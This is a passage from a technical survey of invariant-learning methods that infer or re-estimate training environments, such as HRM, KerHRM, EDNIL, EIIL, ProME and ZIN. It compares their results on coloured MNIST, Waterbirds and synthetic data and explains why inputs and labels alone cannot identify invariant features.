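3. Use the clusters as environments and learn a mask, which gives each column a weight between 0 and 1. The loss includes a charge for each column used and an invariance penalty, which is the variance of the loss gradient across environments.
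4. Treat whatever the mask leaves out as the new variant features, and return to step 2.

In step 2, an example with variant features ψ and label y joins cluster j with probability proportional to

qⱼ · exp(−(y − fⱼ(ψ))² / 2σ²),

where fⱼ is the cluster's model, qⱼ is the cluster's share of the data, and σ sets how strongly errors count. HRM alternates between computing these probabilities and refitting the models until the clusters settle.

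HRM groups examples that share a rule for predicting the label from the features, so two red digits can land in different clusters if one has label 1 and the other label 0. Clustering on the features alone can instead separate red digits from green ones and leave colour equally predictive in both groups.

Clustering uses only the variant features because including invariant ones makes the hidden environments look more alike. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of one environment's images and 10% of the other's, while shape agrees in 75% of both. The difference between the environments, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted label distributions, is 1.76 if we predict from colour alone and 1.42 if we add shape. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that invariant features reduce a model's error at least as much when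 it is applied to another environment as when it is applied to its own.

They also argue that environments supplied by people can be too coarse. In their example, photographs of cats and dogs have a background and a photographer's signature. In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. Most of the cat photographs have Irma's signature in the first environment and Eric's in the second, so comparing the two rules out the signature but not the background. However, 10% of the images in each environment have the opposite background. An algorithm that separated those images from the rest would rule out the background too.

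### HRM after one round and after many

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by stopping HRM after one round. They used two kinds of synthetic regression data. In the first, 95% of the training examples came from an environment that favoured examples whose spurious variables were close to the label, and 5% came from one with a weak opposite relation. In the second, the label caused the spurious variables, with different amounts of noise in different environments. The table gives prediction errors averaged over ten runs. Errors for the first kind of data are also averaged over ten test environments, while those for the second come from the last of the seven test environments, where ERM did worst.

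| Data | ERM | IRM, supplied environments | HRM, one round | HRM, full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind, 10 variables | 0.510 | 0.456 | 0.488 | 0.449 |
| First kind, 40 variables | 0.528 | 0.500 | 0.477 | 0.465 |
| Second kind, 9 invariant and 1 spurious | 0.689 | 0.392 | 1.430 | 0.320 |
| Second kind, 5 invariant and 5 spurious | 0.980 | 0.504 | 0.533 | 0.335 |

The full loop did better than one round every time, but by widely varying amounts. In the third row, one round did much worse than ERM, so much of the gain from repetition was recovery from that poor first result. The error after one round was above 1 even in the training environments, where ERM's was between 0.29 and 0.38, so the first mask had presumably removed useful columns.

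On real data, HRM had the lowest error in 16 of 18 test environments across three tasks (predicting insurance purchases, incomes and house prices). Liu and colleagues did not run the one-round version on these tasks, so the evidence that repeated rounds help comes from the synthetic data.

### A kernel version for images

HRM can always recover its variant features because they are columns in a table. A deep network has no explicit list of features, and it gradually discards variant features as it learns invariant ones. Better invariant learning therefore leaves less variant information to cluster on.

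In *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, the same team (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) solves this by running the loop on features that never change. For each image, their method, KerHRM, computes the gradient of the untrained network's output with respect to its weights. Training a very wide network is approximately equivalent to linear regression on these gradients, called neural tangent features. KerHRM compresses them to 10 to 25 components per image. Each round then has four steps.

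1. Cluster the images by how their current variant features predict the label, as in HRM.
2. Use the clusters to learn a linear predictor with an invariance penalty. Its coefficients form a direction θ in feature space.
3. Train the network itself on the ordinary loss plus a term that keeps the change in its outputs aligned with θ.
4. Subtract from each image's features the part that lies along θ. What remains is the variant features for the next round.

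The subtraction in step 4 plays the role of HRM's mask. If θ captures the digit's shape exactly, the remaining features contain colour but no shape, so the next clustering can group the images only by how colour relates to the label.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a smaller coloured MNIST with 2,500 images per environment and 20% of the labels flipped, so a perfect shape-based classifier scores 80%. Over successive rounds, the inferred environments differed more in how colour relates to the label, and test accuracy rose as well. The next table compares the first round with the finished loop on this dataset and on synthetic data.

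| Test | ERM | KerHRM, one round | KerHRM, full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, accuracy | 10.6% | 29.6% | 64.8% |
| Synthetic classification, weaker spurious feature, accuracy | 40.0% | 67.1% | 72.4% |
| Synthetic classification, stronger spurious feature, accuracy | 25.4% | 61.9% | 69.3% |
| Synthetic regression, weaker selection, error | 5.06 | 4.38 | 4.12 |
| Synthetic regression, stronger selection, error | 5.48 | 3.57 | 3.47 |

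On coloured MNIST, nearly two thirds of the gain over ERM came from rounds after the first. On the synthetic data, the first round produced most of the gain, and further rounds added five to seven percentage points of accuracy or removed 3% to 6% of the error. So the value of updating the partition depends heavily on how good the first one is, which is hard to know in advance.

IRM with the supplied environments reached only 46.8% accuracy on this coloured MNIST. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human-made environments, and the two supplied environments do differ from each other much less than two groups split by whether colour agrees with the label. But the low accuracy may also be because they used far fewer images than Arjovsky and colleagues and, unlike them, chose IRM's settings without looking at the test environment.

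KerHRM was not very sensitive to the number of clusters. The data had two true environments, and accuracy on the harder classification task was 69.3%, 68.7%, 69.8% and 66.8% with two, three, four and five clusters, respectively. Clustering took much longer to converge when the number of clusters was far from the true number of environments.

### EDNIL: partition and model trained together

KerHRM is expensive on large networks. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, replace its clusters with a second neural network that trains alongside the invariant one. Their method is called EDNIL. The second network has a shared body and several output heads, one for each environment, and each head predicts the label in its own way. An example's probability of belonging to environment e is

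P(e | x, y) = exp(−ℓₑ/τ) / Σₑ′ exp(−ℓₑ′/τ),

where ℓₑ is head e's loss on the example and τ is a setting between 0.05 and 0.5.

Suppose one head predicts the label from colour with 90% confidence and the other uses the reverse rule with the same confidence. An image whose colour agrees with its label then has a loss of 0.105 under the first head and 2.303 under the second. With τ = 0.5, it belongs to the first environment with probability 98.8%. If both heads were only 60% confident, the probability would be 69%.

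This network's training objective has three terms. The first raises the probability of each example's most likely environment, which makes the heads more different from one another. The second penalises any dependence between environment and label. Without it, one head could always predict 0 and the other always 1, so every example would have a head that predicts its label perfectly. The third provides feedback from the invariant model. With that model frozen, it penalises the variance of the model's average loss across environments. This discourages the network from sorting examples by the features that the invariant model already uses.

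EDNIL updates its two networks in turn throughout training. Early partitions are noisy, so it weights each environment in the IRM objective in proportion to the average probability that its examples belong there. If that average is 0.95 in one environment and 0.60 in the other, the weights are 0.61 and 0.39. This reduces the influence of an uncertain environment, but it does not reduce the weight of a doubtful example within a confident one.

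Huang and colleagues compared EDNIL with IRM on environments they designed to differ as much as possible, such as a split of coloured MNIST by colour agreement. The table gives accuracy on the hardest test group or distribution. For SNLI, a task of judging how two sentences are related, the hardest group consists of examples where the second sentence alone suggests the wrong answer.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM, designed environments |
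|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Confounded | 40.7% | 70.2% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Coloured MNIST, 20% of labels flipped | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Waterbirds | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| SNLI | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

EDNIL performs nearly as well as training with the designed environments on the first two datasets, where the spurious feature is simple and strong. Its gains are smaller on SNLI and on Waterbirds, where its standard deviation is 4.3 points.

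Huang and colleagues ran an ablation on Adult-Confounded. Removing the feedback from the invariant model lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5% and raised the standard deviation from 0.3 to 3.3. Removing instead the label term, which keeps the environments from turning into classes, lowered accuracy to 41.3%, about the same as ERM. Feedback therefore helps, but much less than the label term. The heads keep training in both cases, so the partition is still updated, and the ablation doesn't show how a partition frozen early in training would have scored.

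EDNIL has a clearer advantage over EIIL in that it is less sensitive to the starting model. Both methods begin with an ERM model, and Huang and colleagues varied how long they trained it on Waterbirds. EDNIL's accuracy stayed fairly constant, while EIIL's depended strongly on the training length. Choosing that length by accuracy on ordinary validation data would have favored the worse option for EIIL. Its validation accuracy was 95.8% with a reference model trained for 500 steps and 94.7% with one trained for 100, but its test results were much worse with the longer training.

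Huang and colleagues also reran KerHRM. On coloured MNIST, with 5,000 training images, its accuracy averaged 58.0% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, and 66.1% over the best five. On Adult-Confounded the standard deviation was 9.3 points, and in some runs accuracy hardly improved from round to round. The steady improvement that Liu and colleagues describe therefore occurs in some runs but not in all.

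### Repeating the inference before invariant training

In *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Mishra and Liu (2022) keep EIIL's search and repeat only the steps before invariant training. They first search as EIIL does, then train a new reference model by ERM on the larger of the two environments and search again with that model. After several rounds (nine in their experiments), they train one invariant model on the last partition. This partition is static, like FEED's, because it is final before invariant training begins.

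The larger environment should contain mostly examples whose label the spurious feature predicts correctly. A model trained on it is less likely to learn other features, so it becomes a more strongly biased reference and gives a cleaner split.

With an ideal reference model, however, repeating the procedure would not change the partition. EIIL's search groups the examples that the model classifies correctly into one environment. If that environment is the larger one, the model already classifies everything in it correctly, so retraining on it has no errors to correct. The procedure can improve the partition only because real networks tend to learn simple rules. A network that classified a few unusual images correctly by their shape may stop using shape when those images are an even smaller part of its training data.

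Mishra and Liu tested this on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. About 98.5% of the training images had the background that usually went with their digit, and the test set paired digits and backgrounds differently. With each round, the smaller environment contained more of the training images whose background didn't match their digit, and the reference model's accuracy on that environment fell. The final model clearly outperformed EIIL's. On coloured MNIST there was hardly any gain, because the first reference model already relied almost entirely on colour. Results did vary less between runs, however.

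The procedure failed when Mishra and Liu raised the share of exceptional images in the two original environments from 1% and 2% to 10% and 20%. ERM could then learn the digits' shapes and performed best. Repeated inference still beat EIIL but did worse than IRM with the original environments, because it had started from a reference model that relied too little on the background.

They also trained with ERM on the inferred environments, giving each the same total weight, and this matched IRM. As with EIIL, much of the benefit appears to come from rebalancing.

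On the synthetic regression problems of Arjovsky and colleagues, re-estimating the partition lowered EIIL's test error in all eight variants, in one case from 32.8 to 15.6. The estimated coefficients did not always move closer to the true causal ones. In one variant, their error rose from 0.40 to 0.49 while the test error fell from 26.1 to 14.7. Mishra and Liu infer that choosing a model by its error on noisy validation data can favour one further from the causal solution.

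### Resampling by confidence

The methods so far assume that spurious features divide the data into a few distinct groups. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem. In a large photograph collection, a few classes have most of the images, and a few colours, poses and backgrounds dominate within each class. Balancing the classes does not correct the imbalance within them. If most tractors appear in fields, a network may label a harvester in a field as a tractor, no matter how many harvesters it has seen.

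Invariant feature learning (IFL) uses the model's current confidence in the correct class as a sign of how common an image's attributes are. It builds two environments. The first samples each class in the ordinary way. The second samples each image with probability proportional to (1 − p)^β, where p is the confidence, and sets β so that the 20% of images in a class with the lowest confidence make up 80% of its sample. Each of these images then appears on average 16 times as often as each of the others. If the confidences were 0.2 for the low-confidence images and 0.9 for the others, β would be 4/3.

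IFL then penalises the distance between each image's features and the average features of its class across both environments. The two environments share many images, so they are not strictly a partition. Sampling within each class keeps the label proportions the same in both, which EIIL's search does not ensure.

The environments are updated much less often than the description suggests. Tang and colleagues train by ERM for 60 epochs, build the environments, and then rebuild them every 20 epochs. Most of their models train for 100 epochs, so the environments change only once, at epoch 80. The penalty weight also rises fivefold at that epoch.

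One evaluation used a version of ImageNet with 4 to 570 training images per class, and test images balanced by class and by clusters of similar appearance.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 34.75% |
| Distance penalty, one environment | 32.82% |
| IRM penalty, two environments | 36.03% |
| IFL, two environments | 37.96% |
| IFL, three environments | 38.32% |
| Random image alterations, no IFL | 38.24% |
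| Random image alterations and IFL | 44.90% |

The distance penalty lowered accuracy with one environment and raised it with two, so the penalty needs the second environment to help. Tang and colleagues explain that the average tractor image in a biased sample shows a tractor in a field, so pulling every image towards that average strengthens the shortcut. The third environment added little. None of their ablations compares environments built once with environments rebuilt later, so the results support resampling by confidence but don't show whether rebuilding the environments helps.

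Confidence is also an imprecise signal, because an image can be hard to classify when its background is rare, the object is small, or the label is wrong. Tang and colleagues exclude corrupted images from their analysis on the grounds that these images have no valid label.

### Assigning whole trajectories

*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies re-estimation to systems that change over time, such as predator and prey populations. Each training example is a trajectory, and trajectories from different environments follow equations with different parameters. Unlike IRM, the method aims to learn both a component shared by all environments and a separate component for each one, and the model uses both to make predictions.

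DynaInfer starts with randomly initialised networks. In each round, it assigns every trajectory to the environment whose current model predicts the trajectory's rate of change with the smallest squared error, then retrains each model on the trajectories assigned to it. Its developers compare this to k-means clustering, with a model in place of each cluster's centre.

Re-estimating the partition can correct a poor start. Suppose four populations grow exponentially at rates 1.0, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and two models start with guesses of 1.02 and 1.08. The first population is assigned to the first model and the other three to the second. If all four count equally, retraining gives rates of 1.0 and 1.67. The population with rate 1.1 is now closer to the first model, so it moves there. Retraining then gives 1.05 and 1.95, and nothing changes after that. Repetition is necessary here because the first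 assignment depends on arbitrary guesses.

Liu and colleagues prove that the training loss never rises from one round to the next. Moving a trajectory to the model that fits it best cannot increase the loss while the models are fixed, and neither can retraining the models while the assignments are fixed. Under a further condition, which holds for models that are linear in their parameters, any fall in the loss exceeds some positive constant, so the loss can fall only a finite number of times. The proof assumes that retraining finds the best possible parameters. It does not show that the final partition is the right one, since the procedure, like k-means, can settle on a poor grouping.

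In experiments on population dynamics, chemical reactions and fluid flow, DynaInfer's inferred environment assignments quickly converged to the true ones. It outperformed three simple alternatives: putting all the trajectories in one environment, giving each its own, and assigning them at random. At test time, it chooses the environment from a short initial segment of the trajectory. An image classifier trained for invariance has no such step, because it is meant to work without knowing the environment.

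Two other recent methods replace the fixed list of environments with a distribution. Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery (2025) learns a distribution over data transformations, so each environment is a way of altering the data instead of a subset of it. DyCIL (2026), a method for graphs that change over time, infers a continuous distribution of environments.

### Low prediction error or a high penalty

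HRM, KerHRM, EDNIL and DynaInfer choose environments so that a separate model can predict the labels (or the rates of change) well in each one. EIIL and CaaM choose environments in which an existing model violates the invariance condition as much as possible. Both approaches can split coloured MNIST by whether colour agrees with the label, but they need different help.

We can compare the two rules on the original coloured MNIST, where colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images and shape agrees in 75%. The first two columns of numbers give the lowest average loss that can be reached with a separate model for each environment. The last column gives the invariance penalty of a reference model that uses only colour.

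| Partition | Loss, models use colour and shape | Loss, models use colour only | Penalty of colour reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied (80% and 90%) | 0.346 | 0.413 | 0.015 |
| Red / green | 0.354 | 0.423 | 0 |
| Colour agrees / disagrees | 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Shape agrees / disagrees | 0 | 0.423 | 0 |
| Label 0 / label 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the separate models can use both features, three of these partitions minimise prediction error equally well. One is the split we want, one would make an invariant learner discard shape, and one gives environments with a single label each. HRM's first round has this problem because it treats every feature as variant. The partition it finds then depends on the starting values and on which rule is easiest to fit, which may be why KerHRM's results varied so much between runs.

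Removing shape from the models' inputs rules out the split by shape agreement. The later rounds of HRM and KerHRM do this once they have identified shape as invariant, and EDNIL's feedback term serves the same purpose. The split by label still has zero loss, so EDNIL needs a separate term against it.

EIIL finds the right split immediately when it maximises the penalty of a reference model that uses colour, but a reference model that used shape would lead it to the wrong split. EIIL could not then correct the split, because its reference model never changes. An error-based loop has some chance of correcting a bad start, because each round changes what the clustering can use.

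The two rules also differ in whether repeating the steps must converge. DynaInfer's two steps lower the same loss, so the loss provably never rises. In a loop such as CaaM's, one step looks for a partition that raises an invariance penalty and the other trains the model to lower one, so no single quantity must improve from round to round. HRM falls between these cases because its clustering step minimises prediction error, but the features it clusters on change every round and the invariant step has a separate objective. Liu and colleagues show that if either the partition or the invariant features are already ideal, the other can be ideal too, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove that the clustering converges.

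## How repeated partitioning can remove the wrong features

When coloured MNIST is partitioned by whether colour agrees with the label, an invariant learner drops colour and keeps shape. A method with a dynamic partition then searches for a new partition. If it bases this search on the improved model, which now uses only shape, it finds a partition that penalises shape.

### Searching again when the model is already right

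The ideal shape-only predictor has logit log 3 = 1.099, so it assigns 75% probability to the class that shape indicates. Creager and colleagues write the slope of an example's loss as the prediction error times the model's output. This slope is 1.099 × (0.75 − 1) = −0.27 where shape agrees with the label and 1.099 × (0.75 − 0) = +0.82 where it disagrees. EIIL's search puts the two kinds of example in separate environments, which gives the shape-only predictor a penalty of 0.75.

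In coloured MNIST, shape disagrees with the label only where random noise has flipped the label, so the second partition separates the correctly labelled images from the mislabelled ones. Shape always matches the label in the first environment and never in the second, while colour matches it 85% of the time in both, so IRM will drop shape and return to colour. If each new partition replaces the last and each step reaches its ideal solution, the procedure will keep alternating between shape and colour.

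| Round | Model before the search | Split the search finds | Penalty of that model | Model after training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | Colour agrees / disagrees | 2.24 | Shape | 75% |
| 2 | Shape | Shape agrees / disagrees | 0.75 | Colour | 10% |
| 3 | Colour | Colour agrees / disagrees | 2.24 | Shape | 75% |

Keeping both partitions doesn't help. Colour violates the invariance condition in the first and shape violates it in the second, so a strict penalty leaves only a model that gives both labels equal probability for every image.

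We can't reliably decide when to stop by checking whether the worst penalty is small enough, because for a predictor that uses one feature, this penalty depends only on how often the feature agrees with the label. If the share is p and the logit is a = log(p/(1 − p)), the penalty is a² · [p² + (1 − p)²]. It is larger for colour in the table only because colour is the better predictor in the training data. If shape were 90% reliable and colour 80%, the penalties would be 3.96 for shape and 1.31 for colour, so a threshold between these values would stop the search at colour, the spurious feature, but let it continue at shape, the invariant one. EIIL's search score is even less informative, because it averages over the whole dataset instead of within each environment. It is 0.44 for the colour predictor and 0.41 for the shape predictor.

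The search finds nothing only if the model's output is constant or the model makes no errors. On Waterbirds, where the labels have no added noise, a perfect bird classifier would end the search. A real network still misclassifies some birds because they are small or in an unusual pose, and the next partition would collect those. A network that has memorised the training set also makes no errors, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the features are invariant.

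Creager and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a second round, using a regression problem whose inputs included both causes and effects of the target. With an ERM reference model, which relied on the effects, EIIL's squared error in the causal coefficients was 0.148, compared with 0.666 for IRM with the supplied environments. They then replaced the reference with hand-coded models that mixed causes and effects in varying proportions, and EIIL did well only when the reference relied mostly on the effects. If the first round of a loop succeeds, the reference model for the second round relies mostly on the causes instead.

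### Four ways to restrict the search

The simplest restriction is to freeze a biased reference model and search for a partition only once, as EIIL does. The search never uses the invariant model, so that model's reliance on shape can't lead to a partition that penalizes shape. This approach assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature from the start and that one partition is enough. The three-feature example shows that one partition is not always enough.

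CaaM searches repeatedly, but only on its confounder branch. If that branch holds colour and the causal branch holds shape, every search splits the data by whether colour agrees with the label, and shape is not penalised. Wang and colleagues say the causal features contribute nothing to this search, but this holds only if the two branches separate the features completely. If part of shape leaks into the confounder branch, a linear classifier can scale it back up. On coloured MNIST the leak would be harmless as long as the confounder branch also held colour, because the best predictor from both features always gives the label that colour indicates. If shape were the more reliable feature, the same leak could make the search penalise shape.

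HRM and KerHRM cluster on the variant features alone, which protects whichever feature the method has classified as invariant, even if the classification is wrong. If an early round mistakes colour for the invariant feature, the variant features will contain shape. The clustering can then split the data by whether shape agrees with the label, and invariant training keeps colour again. The unrestricted loop alternates between colour and shape, but this one can settle permanently on either, so it relies on the early rounds being mostly right.

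A fourth option, used in *ZIN* (2022), is to let the assignments depend only on side information, meaning variables other than the input and the label. Suppose the side information is the year each image was collected. If labelling errors are equally common every year, no grouping of years can separate the correct labels from the flipped ones, so the search cannot produce the split that penalises shape. But some grouping will still expose colour as unreliable if its relation to the label changes from year to year.

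*ZIN* proves that if the side information doesn't preserve the invariant features' relation to the label, training excludes some of those features. If the side information doesn't vary enough to expose every spurious feature, some of them remain. EIIL is a special case in which the side information is each example's own identity, which allows any partition, including the one that isolates the examples with flipped labels.

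### Why alternating updates did not help EIIL

Creager and colleagues report in a footnote that they tried the unrestricted version, updating the partition and the invariant model in turn. This resembles a generative adversarial network, where two networks train against each other. They found no empirical benefit but give no figures. They also mention the conceptual difficulty of ensuring that the model remains invariant across all the environments found during training.

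The calculation above shows why this is difficult. If the model must satisfy every partition, one bad partition can permanently remove a useful feature, but if it must satisfy only the latest partition, it can lose an invariance it had already learned. It is unknown which of these, if either, happened in the experiments.

Several other methods did benefit from repetition, including KerHRM and Mishra and Liu's repeated inference. One difference is what the later searches examine. EIIL's alternating version searched on the model that invariant training was correcting, so the signal for the search should disappear as that model improves. KerHRM searches on what remains after removing the features it considers invariant, and Mishra and Liu retrain their reference model to make it more biased. In both cases, the signal should become cleaner over the rounds.

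The first partitions also differed in quality. On coloured MNIST, the partition from EIIL's single search already worked about as well as the supplied environments, which left little to gain. Mishra and Liu likewise found almost no gain on this dataset. KerHRM had much more room to improve after its first round.

IP-IRM appears to be an exception, because it searches for partitions using the features it is training and still improves on its base methods. But it doesn't discard features, so its results are not evidence that the same loop would be safe for a supervised invariant learner.

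### When an old spurious feature returns

Replacing a partition removes the penalty that kept a spurious feature out of the model. In the three-feature example, once the B split replaces the A split, a model that uses only C can lower its loss per environment from 0.562 to 0.277 by using A again, without increasing the penalty. In the loop between colour and shape, removing the earlier penalty helps, because the model can use shape again in the third round.

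*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* provides related evidence from models trained on one environment after another. Its main experiments used 1,000 images from each coloured MNIST environment. IRM ended with a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as a model that predicts from colour would score. Standard methods for preventing forgetting, several of which could store 100 old images, stayed below 25%.

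The paper's own methods learn a probability distribution over the network's weights and penalise changes from the distribution learned on the previous environment. Their best result was 46.0% with two environments, still below the 50% expected from guessing, and 31.0% with ten. These figures are probably optimistic, because the settings came partly from a search for the best performance in the test environment.

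This evidence bears only indirectly on dynamic partitions, because IRM may never have learned an invariant feature that it could forget. When it trains on one environment at a time, it can't compare environments. A colour predictor with logit log 4 has zero penalty in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time. When training moves to the 90% environment, raising the logit to log 9 makes the penalty zero again. In the same paper, IRM trained on a single environment scored 13.5% at test with 1,000 images and 9.7% with 50,000. IRM reached 67.5% when both environments were available at once, but with 50,000 images in total, so comparing this result with the sequential runs doesn't fairly measure forgetting either.

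Each partition in CaaM or HRM contains at least two environments, so every round allows some comparison between environments. An algorithm that receives its data in sequence can make a similar comparison by splitting each environment as it arrives. When EIIL split the single environment, IRM's test accuracy was 12.7% with 1,000 images, 42.9% with 10,000 and 67.2% with 50,000. This approach therefore needs a lot of data in each environment, and it would not have fixed the sequential runs with 1,000 images each.

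### How many assignments can change

Re-estimation can also fail if examples keep switching environments, because the penalty then pushes the model in a different direction after each update. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on how many examples can switch.

ProME represents each image by a unit-length feature vector. It averages the vectors of each class and rescales the average to unit length to get the class's "prototype". An image's margin is its cosine similarity to its own class's prototype minus its cosine similarity to the other class's prototype. After a period of ordinary training, the images with margins at or below the median form one environment and the rest form the other. The standard version then keeps this partition fixed, while ProME-Refresh recomputes it during invariant training.

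Proposition 2 of the paper compares the partitions from two versions of the network on the same training set. It uses the following quantities.

- ε is the largest distance that any image's feature vector moves between the two versions.
- β is the length of the shortest class average before rescaling, across both classes and both versions. It is small when a class's vectors point in very different directions.
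- L = 2 + 4/β.

The proof follows the movement from the vectors to the median. If no vector moves by more than ε, neither does a class average. Rescaling can enlarge that movement to at most 2ε/β. An image's similarity to a prototype then changes by at most ε + 2ε/β, and its margin, the difference between two similarities, by at most twice as much, which is Lε. If no margin moves by more than Lε, the median can't either. An image can therefore cross the median only if its margin started within 2Lε of it:

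share of images reassigned ≤ share of images with margins within 2Lε of the old median.

Suppose β = 0.8, so that L = 7. If no vector moves by more than 0.01, only images whose margins are within 0.14 of the median can change environment. If 10% of the images are that close, at most 10% change environment. If some vector moves by 0.1, the range widens to 1.4 on either side of the median. Margins lie between −2 and 2, so this range may include nearly every image, in which case the bound barely limits how many can change environment.

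The bound can be loose even when the partition is stable. If training rotates all the feature vectors together, ε may be large, but every margin stays the same and no image switches groups. A single image whose features change a lot also raises ε for the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues point out that assignments may be unstable when class averages are close to zero, which makes L large, or when many margins are close to the median.

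Margins are likely to crowd around the median when exceptions to the spurious relation are rare. Only about 5% of the Waterbirds training images have a background that doesn't match the bird. If those images have the lowest margins, the median falls among the other 95%, whose margins may be very similar. Most of the images that switch groups would then have matching backgrounds, and the exceptions would stay together, so the switching should do less harm than you would expect from the number of switches.

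Stability also doesn't show that a partition is right. Suppose a network on coloured MNIST uses only shape and has identical margins for all the images where shape agrees with the label. A median split would put all the images with flipped labels in the low half, together with an equal number of correctly labelled ones. Shape would agree with the label for 50% of the images in that half and 100% in the other. The shape predictor's penalty would be 0.15, a fifth of its value under EIIL's split, while the colour predictor's penalty would still be zero if ties were broken at random. For a network that used only colour, the corresponding penalty would be 0.14. So even with the smaller penalty on shape, nothing makes repeated median splitting stop once the model uses shape.

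### When to update and when to stop

Most published methods update on a fixed schedule and stop after a fixed amount of training.

| Method | When it makes a partition | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | Once, before invariant training | After one search |
| Repeated environment inference | Repeatedly, before invariant training | After nine rounds |
| CaaM | After each round of training | After 5 to 20 rounds |
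| IP-IRM | Every 30 or 50 epochs | At the end of the planned training |
| IFL | At epoch 60, then every 20 epochs | Usually at epoch 100 |
| ProME-Refresh | After ordinary training, then every 100 steps by default | After 3,000 steps on Waterbirds |

Wang and colleagues write that IP-IRM repeats its two steps "until convergence", but in one 700-epoch experiment they renewed the partition every 50 epochs. DynaInfer can reasonably stop when the assignments no longer change, because both of its steps lower the same loss. For HRM or CaaM, unchanged assignments could equally mean that the method has settled on the wrong feature.

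The update intervals vary widely. With a batch size of 32, 100 steps of ProME-Refresh on Waterbirds cover about 3,200 images, or two thirds of a pass through the training set. IP-IRM makes at least 30 passes between updates. A short interval keeps the partition close to the current model but leaves fewer steps for the penalty to take effect. The number of penalized steps can matter even when the partition is fixed. On Adult-Confounded, Creager and colleagues found that EIIL's performance was somewhat sensitive to this number, and they applied the penalty only for the last 500 steps.

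ProME saves the network at several points during training and chooses between the saved versions afterwards. For each version, it freezes the learned features and trains a new final classifier on group-balanced data, a step called last-layer refitting. It then keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. In the loop between colour and shape, this check could distinguish the good rounds from the bad ones if the validation data included enough images with misleading colours. But it requires group labels for the validation images. ProME also fits the final classifiers on the same images it uses to rank them, so the ranking can favour a classifier that has overfitted.

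## Why inputs and labels alone cannot identify invariant features

ProME's final check needs group labels, and EIIL's safeguard needs labelled data from the expected shift. Both use information that the training inputs and labels don't contain. In 2022, *ZIN* proved that no algorithm can identify invariant features from inputs and labels without such information or an extra assumption.

### One table with two explanations

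The argument starts from a small example modelled on coloured MNIST, with a balanced label and two binary features, shape and colour. Over all the data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, and their errors are independent. Either of two processes could have produced these data, each with two equally common environments.

- **Shape is invariant.** A coin toss sets the shape, and the label matches it with probability 0.75. Colour then matches the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2.
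- **Colour is invariant.** A coin toss sets the colour, and the label matches it with probability 0.85. Shape then matches the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

| Process and environment | Both agree with label | Only shape agrees | Only colour agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape invariant, environment 1 | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
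| Shape invariant, environment 2 | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| **Shape invariant, pooled** | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| Colour invariant, environment 1 | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
| Colour invariant, environment 2 | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
| **Colour invariant, pooled** | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

The two processes produce identical rows once their environments are pooled. With environment labels, comparing shape's agreement across environments would distinguish the processes, because it is 0.75 in both environments of the first but 0.8 and 0.7 in those of the second.

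An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must treat the two cases alike. Suppose the spurious feature's agreement with the label drops to 10% at test. A predictor that follows shape is then 75% accurate if shape is invariant and 10% accurate if colour is. A predictor that follows colour is 10% accurate if shape is invariant and 85% accurate if colour is. A predictor that uses both features must still follow one of them when they disagree.

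### The theorem

Theorem 1 of *ZIN* generalises the example, taking the invariant features to be the direct causes of the label. For any distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments, a different set of "invariant" features that includes a spurious one could have generated the same distribution.

The proof works because we can generate the variables of a joint distribution in any order. To make colour the cause, we draw the colour first, then the label from its observed distribution given the colour, then the shape from its observed distribution given both. Each step needs only a fresh random number. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps just one of them for the spurious features.

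This construction reproduces the pooled data but doesn't include hidden environments in which the relation between shape and label varies. The example does, by treating 0.75 as the average of 0.8 and 0.7, which works only for an imperfect relation. If a bird's appearance determines the label in 100% of the pooled photographs, it must do so in every hidden training environment too. The theorem still applies to such data because the relation could fail in a new environment.

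The argument applies whether an algorithm fixes its partition once or updates it during training. EIIL computes one partition from the inputs, the labels and some random numbers. HRM and CaaM compute a new partition in each round, but this adds no information, because the current model they use was itself learned from the training data. More examples of the same kind don't help either, because the two pooled distributions are equal.

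These methods can still work despite the theorem, because each has a built-in preference that suits some data. EIIL, for example, assumes that an ERM model relies on the spurious feature. Such preferences can be quite reasonable for images. The repeated search that alternated between colour and shape on coloured MNIST had no such preference for choosing between them.

### The same images with the answer reversed

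To test this, *ZIN* introduced MCOLOR, a version of coloured MNIST built by the second process. Colour is invariant, and the digit's shape agrees with the label 80% and 70% of the time in training but 10% at test.

| Method | Coloured MNIST, train | Coloured MNIST, test | MCOLOR, train | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the invariant feature alone | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
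| ERM | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| Learning from failure | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| IRM, true environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

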